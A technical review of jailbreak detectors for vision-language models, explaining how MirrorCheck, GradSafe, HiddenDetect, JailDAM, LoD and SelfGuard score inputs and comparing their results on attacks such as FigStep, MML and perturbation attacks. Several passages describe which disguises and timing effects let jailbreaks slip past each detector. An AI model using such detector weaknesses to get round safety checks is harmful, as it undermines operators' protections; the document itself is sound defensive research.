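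To make detection more robust, MirrorCheck can average several encoders, choose them at random for each input and add a little noise to their weights. The MirrorCheck paper reports tests against attackers who knew the whole system. In one test, on ten images, detection accuracy exceeded 98% with at least seven encoders. In another, with a different attack objective, accuracy was only 50% to 55% with a single encoder known to the attacker, and 75% to 85% with five.

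The larger problem is that a jailbreak can work even when the VLM describes the image accurately. An accurate description of a FigStep image would mention a title and an empty numbered list, and a picture generated from it could look much like the original. The VLM would also describe a generated scene of a weapon accurately. MirrorCheck should therefore catch a jailbreak only if the perturbation also distorts the description. False alarms are possible if the detector uses the VLM's answer to a user's question in place of a description, as Fares and colleagues did in some tests. A short answer, such as a price, contains very little information about the original photo for an image generator to use.

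Later researchers have used CIDER and MirrorCheck as baselines on attacks outside the detectors' scope. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports scores well above chance for both, even on text-only requests, but does not explain what either detector compared when there was no image.

### Comparing gradients with those of harmful prompts

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's loss, which shows how a small change to each parameter would make that answer more or less likely. Making "Sure" more likely after a harmful prompt means undoing some of the model's safety training. Xie and colleagues therefore expected harmful prompts to produce similar gradients in the parameters involved in safety, and harmless prompts to produce different ones.

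To find those parameters, they used two harmful prompts and two harmless ones, which asked for a cake recipe and a story about pets. They divided the gradient of Llama 2 7B into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column of one of its matrices. For each slice, they averaged the gradients of the harmful prompts to get a reference, r_k. They kept the slices where the harmful prompts' gradients had a cosine similarity to r_k more than 1 higher than the harmless prompts' gradients did.

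A cosine cannot be greater than 1, so a slice passes the test only if the gradients of the harmless prompts point, on average, partly away from the reference. About 12% of rows and 4% of columns passed.

GradSafe-Zero, the version without a trained classifier, scores a new prompt x by its average similarity to the reference over the selected slices K:

s(x) = (1/|K|) · Σ_{k∈K} cos(g_k(x), r_k)

Here g_k(x) is the gradient of the new prompt in slice k. A prompt that scores above 0.25 counts as harmful. GradSafe-Adapt instead feeds the separate similarities into a classifier trained on labelled examples.

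Two experiments support the idea that GradSafe measures something about safety training. Xie and colleagues used XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which look risky. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.44 by chance. GradSafe-Zero scored 0.936 with the safety-trained chat version of Llama 2, but only 0.574 with the version that had no safety training. Pairing the prompts with the answer "I'm sorry" instead of "Sure" lowered the score only slightly, to 0.914, while the neutral "I" lowered it to 0.687.

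GradSafe is therefore of little use for a model that has no safety training. It should also miss harm that the model fails to recognise, such as a harmless photo and a harmless question that are dangerous only together. Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe only on text, and other researchers later applied it to VLMs.

Optimised attacks are another likely weakness, because they adjust the input until the model is inclined to comply. Making the model say "Sure" may then require little change to the parameters that support refusal. The results in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* partly fit this explanation. With LLaVA, GradSafe-Adapt had an AUROC of 0.97 on HADES and 0.86 on JOOD, but only 0.77 on VAJM. However, a weaker signal would only move the AUROC closer to 0.5, so it does not explain the reversed ranking on UMK.

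### Reading refusal words from the hidden states

In HiddenDetect, Jiang and colleagues look for signs of refusal in the hidden states that the VLM computes while reading the prompt, which requires no gradients.

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies the hidden state from its last layer by the unembedding matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a hidden state from an earlier layer by W shows roughly which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there.

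Jiang and colleagues built a list of words that signal refusal by giving VLMs harmful requests with images and collecting common words from the refusals. They then examined the five highest-scoring tokens at each layer and added any new ones related to refusal, until they found no more. The final list has 20 tokens. Some express regret, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but about half name harm or danger, such as "illegal", "deadly" and "criminal".

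The refusal vector r has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the 20 listed tokens and 0 for all others. For each layer l, HiddenDetect takes the hidden state h_l at the last token of the prompt and computes

F_l = cos(h_l · W, r)

F_l is high when the listed tokens have high scores compared with the rest of the vocabulary.

Not every layer is equally informative. To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six harmful prompts and six harmless ones through the model and subtracted the averages:

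F′_l = mean F_l (harmful) − mean F_l (harmless)

They selected the range from the first to the last layer whose difference was larger than the final layer's. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, this gave layers 16 to 29. Hua and colleagues used layers 22 to 26 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the choice does not carry over between models.

The final score is the area under the curve of F_l across the selected layers, calculated with the trapezoidal rule:

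s = Σ_{l=a}^{b−1} (F_l + F_{l+1}) / 2

HiddenDetect flags the input if s exceeds a threshold.

### A worked example

For example, a model might have six layers and a vocabulary of four words: "sorry", "illegal", "cake" and "red". The first two are the refusal words, so r = (1, 1, 0, 0).

Suppose an openly harmful prompt gives word scores of (2, 1, 2, 0) at layer 4. Their dot product with r is 2 + 1 = 3. The score vector has length 3 and r has length √2, so F₄ = 3 / (3√2) ≈ 0.71. A harmless prompt with scores of (0, 1, 2, 2) gives F₄ = 1 / (3√2) ≈ 0.24.

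Suppose the differences F′ for layers 1 to 6 are 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Layers 3, 4 and 5 exceed the final layer's 0.10, so the detector uses those three. The score is (F₃ + F₄)/2 + (F₄ + F₅)/2, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Input | F₃ | F₄ | F₅ | F₆ (not used) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful prompt | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.11 | flagged |
| Jailbreak | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | flagged |
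| Jailbreak with a later signal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | passed |
| Harmless prompt | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 | passed |

The third input produces a strong refusal signal, but mostly after the selected layers, so it scores almost the same as the harmless prompt. The numbers are invented, but Jiang and colleagues found a similar delay in real attacks.

### When the refusal signal appears

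Jiang and colleagues measured F_l at each layer for direct requests and jailbreaks, with and without images. Direct harmful requests gave a strong signal across the layers, even with a matching generated picture. Jailbreaks gave a weaker signal that peaked in later layers, and the peak came later still when they included generated pictures. Attacks with later peaks succeeded more often.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra processing that indirect requests require. The model must first work out what the user wants. When there is an image, it must also combine the image with the text, which may leave fewer layers in which to develop a refusal. The correlation does not prove that the delay causes the jailbreak, because harder attacks might both delay the signal and succeed for some other reason. An image alone does not seem to be the main problem, since direct requests kept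 their strong signal when a matching picture accompanied them.

Two further experiments show that the selected layers matter. On FigStep images, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.83 with the selected layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50, or chance, without the selected layers. On MM-SafetyBench, the figures were 0.98, 0.96 and 0.75. Using only the selected layers instead of all of them improved detection a lot on FigStep but very little on MM-SafetyBench.

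Jiang and colleagues also multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA and gave it harmless requests that contained alarming words. Refusals rose from 33 to 47 with a multiplier of 1.1, and to 49 with a multiplier of 1.2. The layers therefore seem to influence refusal as well as reflect it, although changing 14 layers at once could have other effects on the model.

Jiang and colleagues compared refusal scores for FigStep attacks and harmless MM-Vet questions across the model's layers. The two groups were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. By the final layer, many attacks had lower refusal scores than the harmless questions, so a detector that used only that layer would miss part of the signal.

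Wei and colleagues' work on jailbreak-related shifts suggested that an attack can suppress refusal while the model still recognises the harm. HiddenDetect may be less vulnerable to this than the name of its vector implies, because many of its 20 tokens describe harm. An attack that suppresses "sorry" could still leave "illegal" with a high score. However, these tokens could also cause false alarms, since a harmless question about criminal law or a warning label might raise their scores.

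HiddenDetect should have the most difficulty with attacks whose harmful purpose becomes clear only late in the model's processing. MML is probably one of these, because the model has to decode the request before it can detect the harm. HiddenDetect should also fail when the model never detects the harm, or has too little safety training to respond to it. GradSafe depends on the protected model in the same way, and so does JailGuard, except when an attack makes the model's answers diverge for some other reason.

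### Attack examples used without training

None of the five detectors trains a classifier on attacks, leaving aside GradSafe-Adapt. Their designers nevertheless used attack examples to choose settings.

| Detector | Attack examples used | What they helped to set |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 70% of a data set covering 15 types of attack | the mix of alterations |
| CIDER | perturbed images | the share of ordinary photos allowed to pass |
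| MirrorCheck | perturbed images | the threshold |
| GradSafe-Zero | one jailbreak template | the selected slices and the reference gradient |
| HiddenDetect | a few typographic and role-play jailbreaks | the selected layers |

JailGuard depends most heavily on known attacks. Zhang and colleagues used optimisation to find the mix of alterations that best detected them, so the default version is closer to a tuned detector than to a fixed rule. Comparing answers, its basic method, does not need this step. An operator can also use CIDER and MirrorCheck without known attacks by setting the threshold on harmless inputs alone, as Liang and colleagues did in their comparison.

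GradSafe-Zero used a jailbreak template as one of its two harmful prompts, but it does not seem to need one. Xie and colleagues also tested pairs drawn at random from ten harmful prompts, eight of which were plain requests. The average score on XSTest fell only from 0.936 to 0.911, though scores varied noticeably between pairs.

Jiang and colleagues chose HiddenDetect's layers using six harmful prompts, three of which resemble attacks they later tested it on. One asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list, as FigStep does, and two use a picture with a harmful phrase printed at the bottom, in the style of MM-SafetyBench. Neither test set is therefore strictly an unseen attack. Six prompts provide far less information than a training set would, and they determine only where the range of layers begins and ends. But using that range raised the AUROC on FigStep images from 0.64 to 0.83,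 and it is not known how much of the gain would remain if the layers had been chosen using plainly harmful prompts alone.

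## Detectors trained on harmless or plainly harmful inputs

JailDAM, LoD and SelfGuard use a model of harmless inputs instead of the designer's fixed rule. All three use an autoencoder, a small neural network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and rebuild the input from them. An autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs should rebuild new harmless inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of its error can serve as a score. Researchers call a detector that models only harmless inputs a one-class detector.

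A harmless X-ray or a request for help with a knitting pattern may differ from the training data as much as an attack does. To reduce false alarms on such inputs, all three detectors first convert each input into a list of numbers related to harm, then apply the autoencoder to that list. To identify harm, JailDAM uses a written content policy and LoD uses plainly harmful requests. SelfGuard uses a policy and artificial attacks made from harmless inputs.

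### JailDAM: comparing inputs with a list of harmful concepts

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that operators often have guidelines on what their service should refuse but no collection of jailbreaks. Nian and colleagues had GPT-4o turn such guidelines into 40 short concepts for each category of harm. GPT-4o does this once, before training. The concepts include "Money laundering" and "Wildlife smuggling" for illegal activity, and "Racial slurs" and "Dog whistles" for hate speech.

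An encoder called CLIP, which gives texts and images comparable vectors, then turns each concept into a vector. These vectors form the memory P. When a user sends an input, CLIP also encodes its text and its image, and JailDAM computes how closely each relates to every concept:

Z_m = softmax(E(S_m) · P_mᵀ / √d), for m = text and m = image

E(S_m) is the vector of the text or image, and d is its number of entries. The softmax function turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, with the most weight on the closest concepts. Even the weights for a photo of a cake add up to 1, so the useful information is in how the weight is distributed.

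JailDAM joins the two lists into one, Z = (Z_text, Z_image), and trains an autoencoder D on harmless inputs to minimise the mean squared difference between D(Z) and Z. It then flags any input whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. For example, a question about a recipe may relate weakly to many concepts, while a request about forged banknotes relates strongly to a few. The second pattern is rare in the training data, so its error should be larger.

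Unlike GradSafe and HiddenDetect, JailDAM needs no access to the VLM and does not depend on its safety training, but it does depend on CLIP. If an attacker disguises a request so that the VLM can decode it but CLIP cannot, the weights may look like those of a harmless input. MML's mirrored writing and scrambled word lists could have this effect.

### How JailDAM changes its memory during use

JailDAM keeps updating the memory after training, so that it can learn about kinds of harm that the policy did not mention. The update has three steps:

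1. Check whether the input's largest concept weight exceeds a threshold γ.
2. If it does, take the K closest concepts and subtract their weighted average from the input's vector: R = S − Σ w_i P_i.
3. Replace the least-used concept in the memory with R and reset its usage counter.

R represents the part of the input that the stored concepts do not capture. It replaces one of those concepts, while the autoencoder stays the same. Harmless training inputs rarely have much weight on the replaced concept, so the autoencoder has been trained mostly on small weights in that position. A later input that resembles R will have a large weight there and should produce a large reconstruction error.

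The JailDAM paper gives two different conditions for an update. Its equation requires a strong match with a stored concept, so JailDAM would learn from inputs that already look harmful. The caption of its overview diagram instead describes an update when the match is weak, which would make JailDAM learn from anything unfamiliar, including many harmless inputs.

Nian and colleagues measured the effect of the updates on three test sets:

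| Test set | AUROC without updates | AUROC with updates |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| FigStep | 0.838 | 0.945 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 0.853 | 0.873 |

The size of the gain from updating is uncertain, because the same paper reports two scores for JailDAM with updates on JailBreakV-28K, and they differ by over three times the gain. In the paper's main comparison, JailDAM with updates scores 0.947 on JailBreakV-28K and 0.961 on FigStep.

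The updates also weaken the claim that JailDAM works without attack data. The test set contained 528 jailbreaks and only 218 harmless questions, so attacks provided most of the opportunities to update the memory. The inputs were not labelled as attacks or harmless, but JailDAM could still store features of one FigStep image and use them to recognise the next. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, harmless inputs would cause a much larger share of the updates. The results without updates are therefore a better guide to how well JailDAM would detect an attack on first encounter.

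A second ablation experiment varied the number of concepts per category from 5 to 100. AUROC rose sharply from 5 to 15 concepts, levelled off until 40 and then fell slightly.

### LoD: one classifier for each layer

LoD reads the VLM's hidden states, so it requires white-box access. For each layer l, Liang and colleagues take the hidden state h_l at the last token of the prompt and train a linear classifier on it:

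p_l = σ(w_l · h_l + b_l), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here w_l is a vector of learned weights and b_l is a learned constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so p_l is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the input is harmful. Training uses 100 pairs, each with one harmless and one plainly harmful input, and validation uses another 100. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful instructions, and the harmless ones from a different source.

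Some layers contain little information about harm. LoD keeps only the layers whose classifier is right on more than 90% of the validation inputs, and joins their probabilities into one vector:

s = (p_1, p_2, …, p_n)

This shrinks the input considerably. In a VLM with 32 selected layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, 131,072 numbers become 32.

Liang and colleagues then train an autoencoder A on the vectors of 320 harmless inputs, with 80 more for validation. It produces a rebuilt vector ŝ = A(s), and the detector's score is the mean squared error:

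E(s) = (1/n) · Σ (p_l − p̂_l)²

LoD flags the input if E(s) exceeds the threshold.

### A worked example with four layers

Suppose we select four layers of a VLM. At layer 2, a jailbreak has the hidden state h₂ = (2, −1), and the classifier has w₂ = (1, 0.5) and b₂ = −1.1. Then w₂ · h₂ + b₂ = 2 − 0.5 − 1.1 = 0.4, and σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. The classifiers at the other three layers give 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, so s = (0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.20).

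Suppose also that, across harmless inputs, the probabilities at layers 1 and 2 rise and fall together, while those at layers 3 and 4 stay near 0.10. A very simple autoencoder could then compress the vector to one number, z = (p₁ + p₂)/2, and rebuild it as (z, z, 0.10, 0.10).

For the jailbreak, z = 0.35, so the rebuilt vector is (0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10). The squared errors are 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.01, and their mean is about 0.036, which is above this example's threshold of 0.02.

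| Input | s | Rebuilt vector | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple harmless question | (0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.001 | passed |
| Complex harmless question | (0.60, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.55, 0.55, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.004 | passed |
| Plainly harmful request | (0.70, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90) | (0.80, 0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.325 | flagged |
| Jailbreak | (0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.036 | flagged |

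The jailbreak's probabilities are all quite low. If harmless inputs commonly reach 0.60 at the first two layers and 0.20 at the last two, no single layer's probability would reveal the jailbreak. The autoencoder detects it because its probabilities at layers 1 and 2 differ. The complex harmless question has a higher total than the jailbreak, but it passes because it follows the usual pattern.

The numbers are invented, and the actual autoencoder is a nonlinear network that can learn more complicated patterns. But Liang and colleagues measured six attacks and found that harmless and attacked inputs do overlap at individual layers.

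### What each part of LoD contributes

Liang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of LoD at a time. The complete method had an average AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 on each of three VLMs.

Removing the classifiers hurt detection most. The autoencoder then had to rebuild the raw hidden states of all layers, and in the earlier *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* the AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48. These values are below chance, so attacks tended to get lower reconstruction errors than harmless inputs. This is probably because raw hidden states also encode an input's subject and wording. Harmless test questions vary a lot in both, whereas attacks made with one method share a template and may be easier to rebuild. An autoencoder on its own therefore detects unfamiliar inputs, and the classifiers are needed to make its error a measure of harm.

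Without the autoencoder, LoD flagged an input if any layer's probability exceeded that layer's threshold, set at the 95th percentile of harmless inputs. This version had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. The comparison probably exaggerates the autoencoder's contribution, because with around 30 layers, each with a 5% false alarm rate, many harmless inputs will exceed at least one threshold. If the rule gives only a yes or no, its AUROC is the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless inputs that pass. A rule that caught every attack but flagged roughly a quarter of harmless inputs would score 0.86 to 0.88. A simple average of the layer probabilities would be a fairer baseline, but the ablations don't include one.

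Liang and colleagues also replaced the classifiers' probabilities with HiddenDetect's refusal scores and kept the autoencoder. With LLaVA, this reduced the average AUROC from 0.98 to 0.81. The choice of layers mattered much less. The average AUROC stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 when they varied the minimum accuracy required of a layer's classifier from 80% to 99%.

Another experiment tested whether the autoencoder would benefit from harmful examples. Liang and colleagues gave it plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and added a penalty for rebuilding them too well:

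L = MSE_harmless + 0.1 · max(0, 2 − MSE_harmful)

The average AUROC rose slightly on LLaVA and CogVLM but fell from 0.984 to 0.973 on Qwen2.5-VL. Results for individual attacks changed more. On CogVLM, AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.99 for MML but fell from 0.97 to 0.90 for JOOD. AUROC for JOOD also fell on the other two VLMs. Training on harmful examples that contain no jailbreaks seems to make the autoencoder better at detecting some attacks and worse at detecting others.

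### SelfGuard: making artificial attacks from harmless inputs

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on harmless image-question pairs and altered copies of them that stand in for attacks. Like JailDAM, it uses CLIP, so it needs no access to the VLM. Its training set contains only 239 harmless pairs, all from MM-Vet v2.

Jing and colleagues alter the pairs in three ways:

- **Mismatched content.** Half of these copies combine an image with a question about another image. In a quarter, a language model replaces key objects in the question with others, and in the remaining quarter a black block covers half the image.
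- **Inserted harmful concepts.** The program picks a concept from a memory like JailDAM's, inserts a description of it into the question and prints a related phrase on the image.
- **Misleading formats.** A language model writes a sentence in the style of a role-play instruction, which goes into the question. The program also prints a harmless distraction, such as "cute puppy", on the image.

Each kind of alteration has its own training task and its own score. For mismatches, a classifier C receives the CLIP vectors of the image, f_i, and of the question, f_q. It estimates the probability that the two do not belong together:

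S_mismatch = C(f_i, f_q)

For harmful concepts, SelfGuard computes the same kind of concept weights as JailDAM, z_i for the image and z_q for the question. An autoencoder rebuilds them, and the score is its error:

S_concept = ‖ẑ_i − z_i‖² + ‖ẑ_q − z_q‖²

Jing and colleagues add two training goals that JailDAM lacks. The rebuilt weights should be spread evenly over the concepts when the input is harmless, and a classifier should be able to identify an inserted concept from the weights.

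The third task trains SelfGuard to ignore harmless changes of wording and layout but react to misleading ones. It compares an input with a harmless rewording and with a misleading version. If the similarities are s⁺ and s⁻, the score is

S_format = −log( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻)) )

The score is low when the input is closer to the harmless version. Computing the score for a new input requires both versions, but Jing and colleagues do not explain how SelfGuard obtains them.

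The final score is a weighted sum:

E(X) = α · S_mismatch + β · S_format + γ · S_concept

The weights α and β balance the training tasks, and SelfGuard learns them along with the rest of the network. The weight γ is the average of three other learned weights, one for each training goal of the concept task. Weights that balance training tasks may not be the best for combining scores. Performance on MM-SafetyBench improved as the weights' starting value rose from 0.3 to 0.5, then stayed about the same up to 0.7.

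### Which of SelfGuard's scores matter

Jing and colleagues tested every combination of the three scores. The table shows the AUROC, with harmless inputs from MM-Vet in each case.

| Scores used | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV-28K | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 0.875 | 0.916 | 0.905 |
| Concept | 0.914 | 0.782 | 0.846 |
| Format | 0.854 | 0.825 | 0.791 |
| Mismatch and concept | 0.945 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
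| Mismatch and format | 0.909 | 0.920 | 0.933 |
| Concept and format | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.982 |

The detector does better with all three scores than with any two, so each score contributes. Used alone, the concept score works best on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful topic is usually visible, and worst on JailBreakV-28K, which consists largely of disguised text.

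More surprisingly, the mismatch score does best alone on the other two sets, even though it does not measure harm. Wei and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded more often when the picture matched the text more closely, which suggests that a mismatch would be a poor sign of danger. The classifier may be responding to a simpler difference between the datasets, since MM-Vet's questions are about the content of the picture, while image and text relate differently in FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, whether or not the request is harmful.

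The choice of harmless training data also matters. With attacks from JailBreakV-28K, SelfGuard trained on MM-Vet had an AUROC of 0.977 when the harmless test inputs came from MM-Vet and 0.972 when they came from SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images. When trained on SEED-Bench instead, it scored 0.940 and 0.947 on the same two tests. Training on MM-Vet gave better results even on new SEED-Bench questions, so familiarity with the test data doesn't fully explain the difference. MM-Vet may be a better training set because its questions are more varied.

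### Does LoD recognise harm or the style of a data set?

LoD's classifiers learn from harmful requests in one data set and harmless inputs in another, and the two sets differ in more than harmfulness. If the harmful set consists of short commands and the harmless set of questions, a classifier can separate them perfectly by recognising commands. It would then flag harmless commands and miss harmful questions.

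There is good evidence that classifiers trained on the hidden states of text-only models can miss openly harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on seven language models, using harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful ones from either of two other datasets. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new examples from the same datasets, but the classifiers recognised only 0% to 31% of the harmful instructions in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench.

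To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues made harmful requests harmless while otherwise keeping their wording, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When a language model rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had therefore relied heavily on sentence patterns. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, without access to hidden states, did almost as well on the original data sets.

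LoD differs from these classifiers in ways that may protect it. Wang and colleagues mainly used the last layer, while LoD combines many layers and bases its decision on how unusual the combination is. LoD also did well on attacks worded quite differently from AdvBench, such as the long game scenario in MML. A detector that had learned only AdvBench's style would probably miss many of these.

Liang and colleagues address the worry by replacing AdvBench with HarmBench and training the classifiers again.

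| VLM | Average AUROC with AdvBench | Average AUROC with HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| CogVLM | 0.971 | 0.985 |

They conclude that LoD has learned about unsafe intent in general, rather than the superficial features of one set of prompts. The result shows that LoD does not need AdvBench in particular. But both sets consist mainly of short, direct instructions, and the classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained on other data failed badly on both. A pattern that separates AdvBench from the harmless inputs may well separate HarmBench from them too. A harder test would use harmful requests written as questions, or pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same wording.

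The results also depend on which harmless inputs are used for testing. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, the average AUROC on each of the three VLMs was 0.9999 with harmless inputs from SEED-Bench and 0.97 to 0.98 with those from MM-Vet v2. On LLaVA, the average reconstruction error was about 0.01 for SEED-Bench, 0.11 for MM-Vet v2 and 0.48 to 0.90 for the five attacks. Most attacks were clearly separate from both harmless sets, which is evidence in LoD's favour. But the tenfold difference between the two harmless sets shows that the score also reflects things other than harm.

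This difference matters when an operator sets a threshold. In that version of the work, Liang and colleagues used a third harmless set, MOAT, to set the threshold for LLaVA at 0.075, and the average MM-Vet v2 question scored above it. They later used held-out MM-Vet v2 questions, which raised the threshold to 0.253.

Liang and colleagues also report that harmless exam questions in art, computer science and mathematics scored about as low as those in MM-Vet v2, which they take as further evidence that LoD does not simply flag unfamiliar inputs. However, the harmless request for Python code that scored above an MML attack was an instruction, not a question. They attribute its high score to the complexity of turning a picture into code, but a classifier that associates instructions with harm could also produce this result. One example is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

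### How far SelfGuard's artificial attacks resemble real ones

At least two of Jing and colleagues' three alterations look a lot like known attacks, although they describe all three as violations of the regularities in harmless inputs. Printing a harmful phrase on a picture is close to what MM-SafetyBench does, and inserting a role-play instruction is one of the oldest ways to jailbreak a language model. Jing and colleagues also illustrate the three cues with an example from MM-SafetyBench, one of their test sets. SelfGuard's training data contains no attack examples, but its designers built their knowledge of attacks into the training procedure.

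They reply that they used no real jailbreaks or templates from the test sets to create the altered pairs, and that they aimed to model general signs of attack without covering every method. This addresses the concern that they copied test data, but it doesn't show how well SelfGuard would detect an attack that has none of the three cues.

Jing and colleagues also tested SelfGuard on images with optimised perturbations, which none of their alterations imitate. The AUROC was 0.96 or higher at every perturbation size. This is their best evidence that SelfGuard can detect something it was not built for. However, perturbation attacks usually leave the harmful request in the text, where the concept score could detect it without using the image. The test therefore shows that the perturbations did not prevent detection, but not necessarily that SelfGuard detected the perturbations themselves.

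Another test checked whether SelfGuard merely reacts to writing in an image. It compared FigStep images with harmless XSTest prompts rendered in the same style, with varied fonts, sizes and colours in both groups. SelfGuard separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, while JailDAM scored 0.545.

The images in this test are well matched, but the accompanying text may not be. Every harmless image came with the instruction "Answer the question in the image," whereas FigStep normally asks the model to fill in the list. If the harmful images kept FigStep's usual instruction, a detector could tell the groups apart from the text alone. SelfGuard would be well suited to this because it was trained on misleading instructions inserted into the text. Repeating the test with the same instruction for both groups would show how much SelfGuard relies on the writing in the images.

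Jing and colleagues also used harmful examples to set the threshold for results that require one, such as false positive rates. They set it using 60 harmless inputs and 60 harmful ones from MM-SafetyBench. An operator without attack examples would have to choose a threshold from harmless inputs alone, and might get a different balance of errors. This does not affect the ablations, which report AUROC, a measure that does not depend on a threshold.

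### What the policy-based detectors know about the test topics

JailDAM and SelfGuard have a further advantage in tests because their concepts cover the topics they are tested on. For JailDAM, Nian and colleagues list 13 categories of harmful content, from illegal activity to government decisions, with almost the same names as the 13 scenarios in MM-SafetyBench. Jing and colleagues use the same taxonomy for SelfGuard.

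SelfGuard's concept score worked better when its memory covered more categories. Its AUROC was 0.736 with one category, 0.801 with four, 0.856 with seven, 0.903 with ten and 0.914 with all thirteen. Adding more descriptions of each concept helped less, raising the AUROC from 0.885 with ten descriptions to 0.914 with forty. A detector that uses only this score would probably do worse on a harmful topic that the policy does not cover, although SelfGuard's other two scores might compensate.

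An operator can reasonably list the topics a service should refuse before anyone has attacked it, and the list remains useful when attackers invent new disguises. The three designs avoid attack examples to different degrees. JailDAM trains without them but can learn from attacks during the test, LoD trains on harmful requests without disguises, and SelfGuard trains on imitations of disguises.

Each of them still needs a sample of harmless inputs to define what is normal. Hua and colleagues argue that this is the main weakness of one-class detectors, because such detectors tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for malicious ones.

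## Comparisons on attacks the detectors had not seen

The LoD and SelfGuard papers each compare their detector with older ones on attacks not used in its training. Each new detector scored best on nearly every attack. How much this lead means depends largely on the harmless inputs in the tests and on where the older detectors' scores came from.

### LoD against five untrained detectors

Liang and colleagues used six attacks: FC-Attack, JOOD, HADES, MML, VAJM and UMK. They compared 400 attacked inputs with 400 harmless questions from MM-Vet v2, and repeated the test on LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and CogVLM. The other detectors were the five that need no training, including the untrained version of GradSafe. The table shows each detector's average AUROC over the six attacks and its worst result.

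| Detector | LLaVA: average | LLaVA: worst | Qwen2.5-VL: average | Qwen2.5-VL: worst | CogVLM: average | CogVLM: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoD | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.984 | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.880 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.823 | 0.327 | 0.775 | 0.570 | 0.829 | 0.695 |
| GradSafe | 0.635 | 0.035 | 0.941 | 0.890 | 0.644 | 0.356 |
| MirrorCheck | 0.562 | 0.357 | 0.503 | 0.263 | 0.596 | 0.431 |
| CIDER | 0.443 | 0.197 | 0.567 | 0.150 | 0.484 | 0.150 |
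| JailGuard | 0.476 | 0.345 | 0.476 | 0.226 | 0.592 | 0.396 |

LoD scored highest in 15 of the 18 combinations of attack and VLM. GradSafe scored highest in the other three, all on MML, with 0.990, 0.985 and 1.000. MML was the hardest attack for both LoD and HiddenDetect on every VLM. A detector's worst result matters because an operator cannot choose which attack arrives. On LLaVA, HiddenDetect averaged 0.823 but ranked an MML attack below a harmless question about two times in three.

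GradSafe's 0.035 on LLaVA was for the UMK attack. This is far below chance, although Liang and colleagues call it near-random, and it means that GradSafe usually ranked attacks below harmless inputs. Raising the alarm on low scores instead of high ones would turn 0.035 into 0.965, but it would also turn GradSafe's 0.990 on MML into 0.010. An operator who has seen neither attack can't know which rule to use. The reversal also depends on the model, since GradSafe scored 0.944 on UMK with Qwen2.5-VL.

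The three detectors that use only inputs and outputs were close to chance on average. MirrorCheck was designed for perturbation attacks such as VAJM, on which it scored 0.912 against LLaVA but only 0.347 against Qwen2.5-VL. Surprisingly, CIDER scored 0.942 on FC-Attack with Qwen2.5-VL, even though it is designed to detect adversarial noise and FC-Attack's flowcharts contain none. It may have responded to some other difference between diagrams and the pictures in MM-Vet v2.

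On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the three VLMs, LoD scored 0.984, only slightly above GradSafe's 0.941. GradSafe needs two harmful prompts and two harmless ones to set up, whereas LoD needs several hundred examples. HiddenDetect may also be better than its results in the table. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, which used the same detectors and VLMs, reports running HiddenDetect on one layer each of Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM, compared with 14 layers of LLaVA. Hua and colleagues used five layers of Qwen2.5-VL.

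### A larger sample

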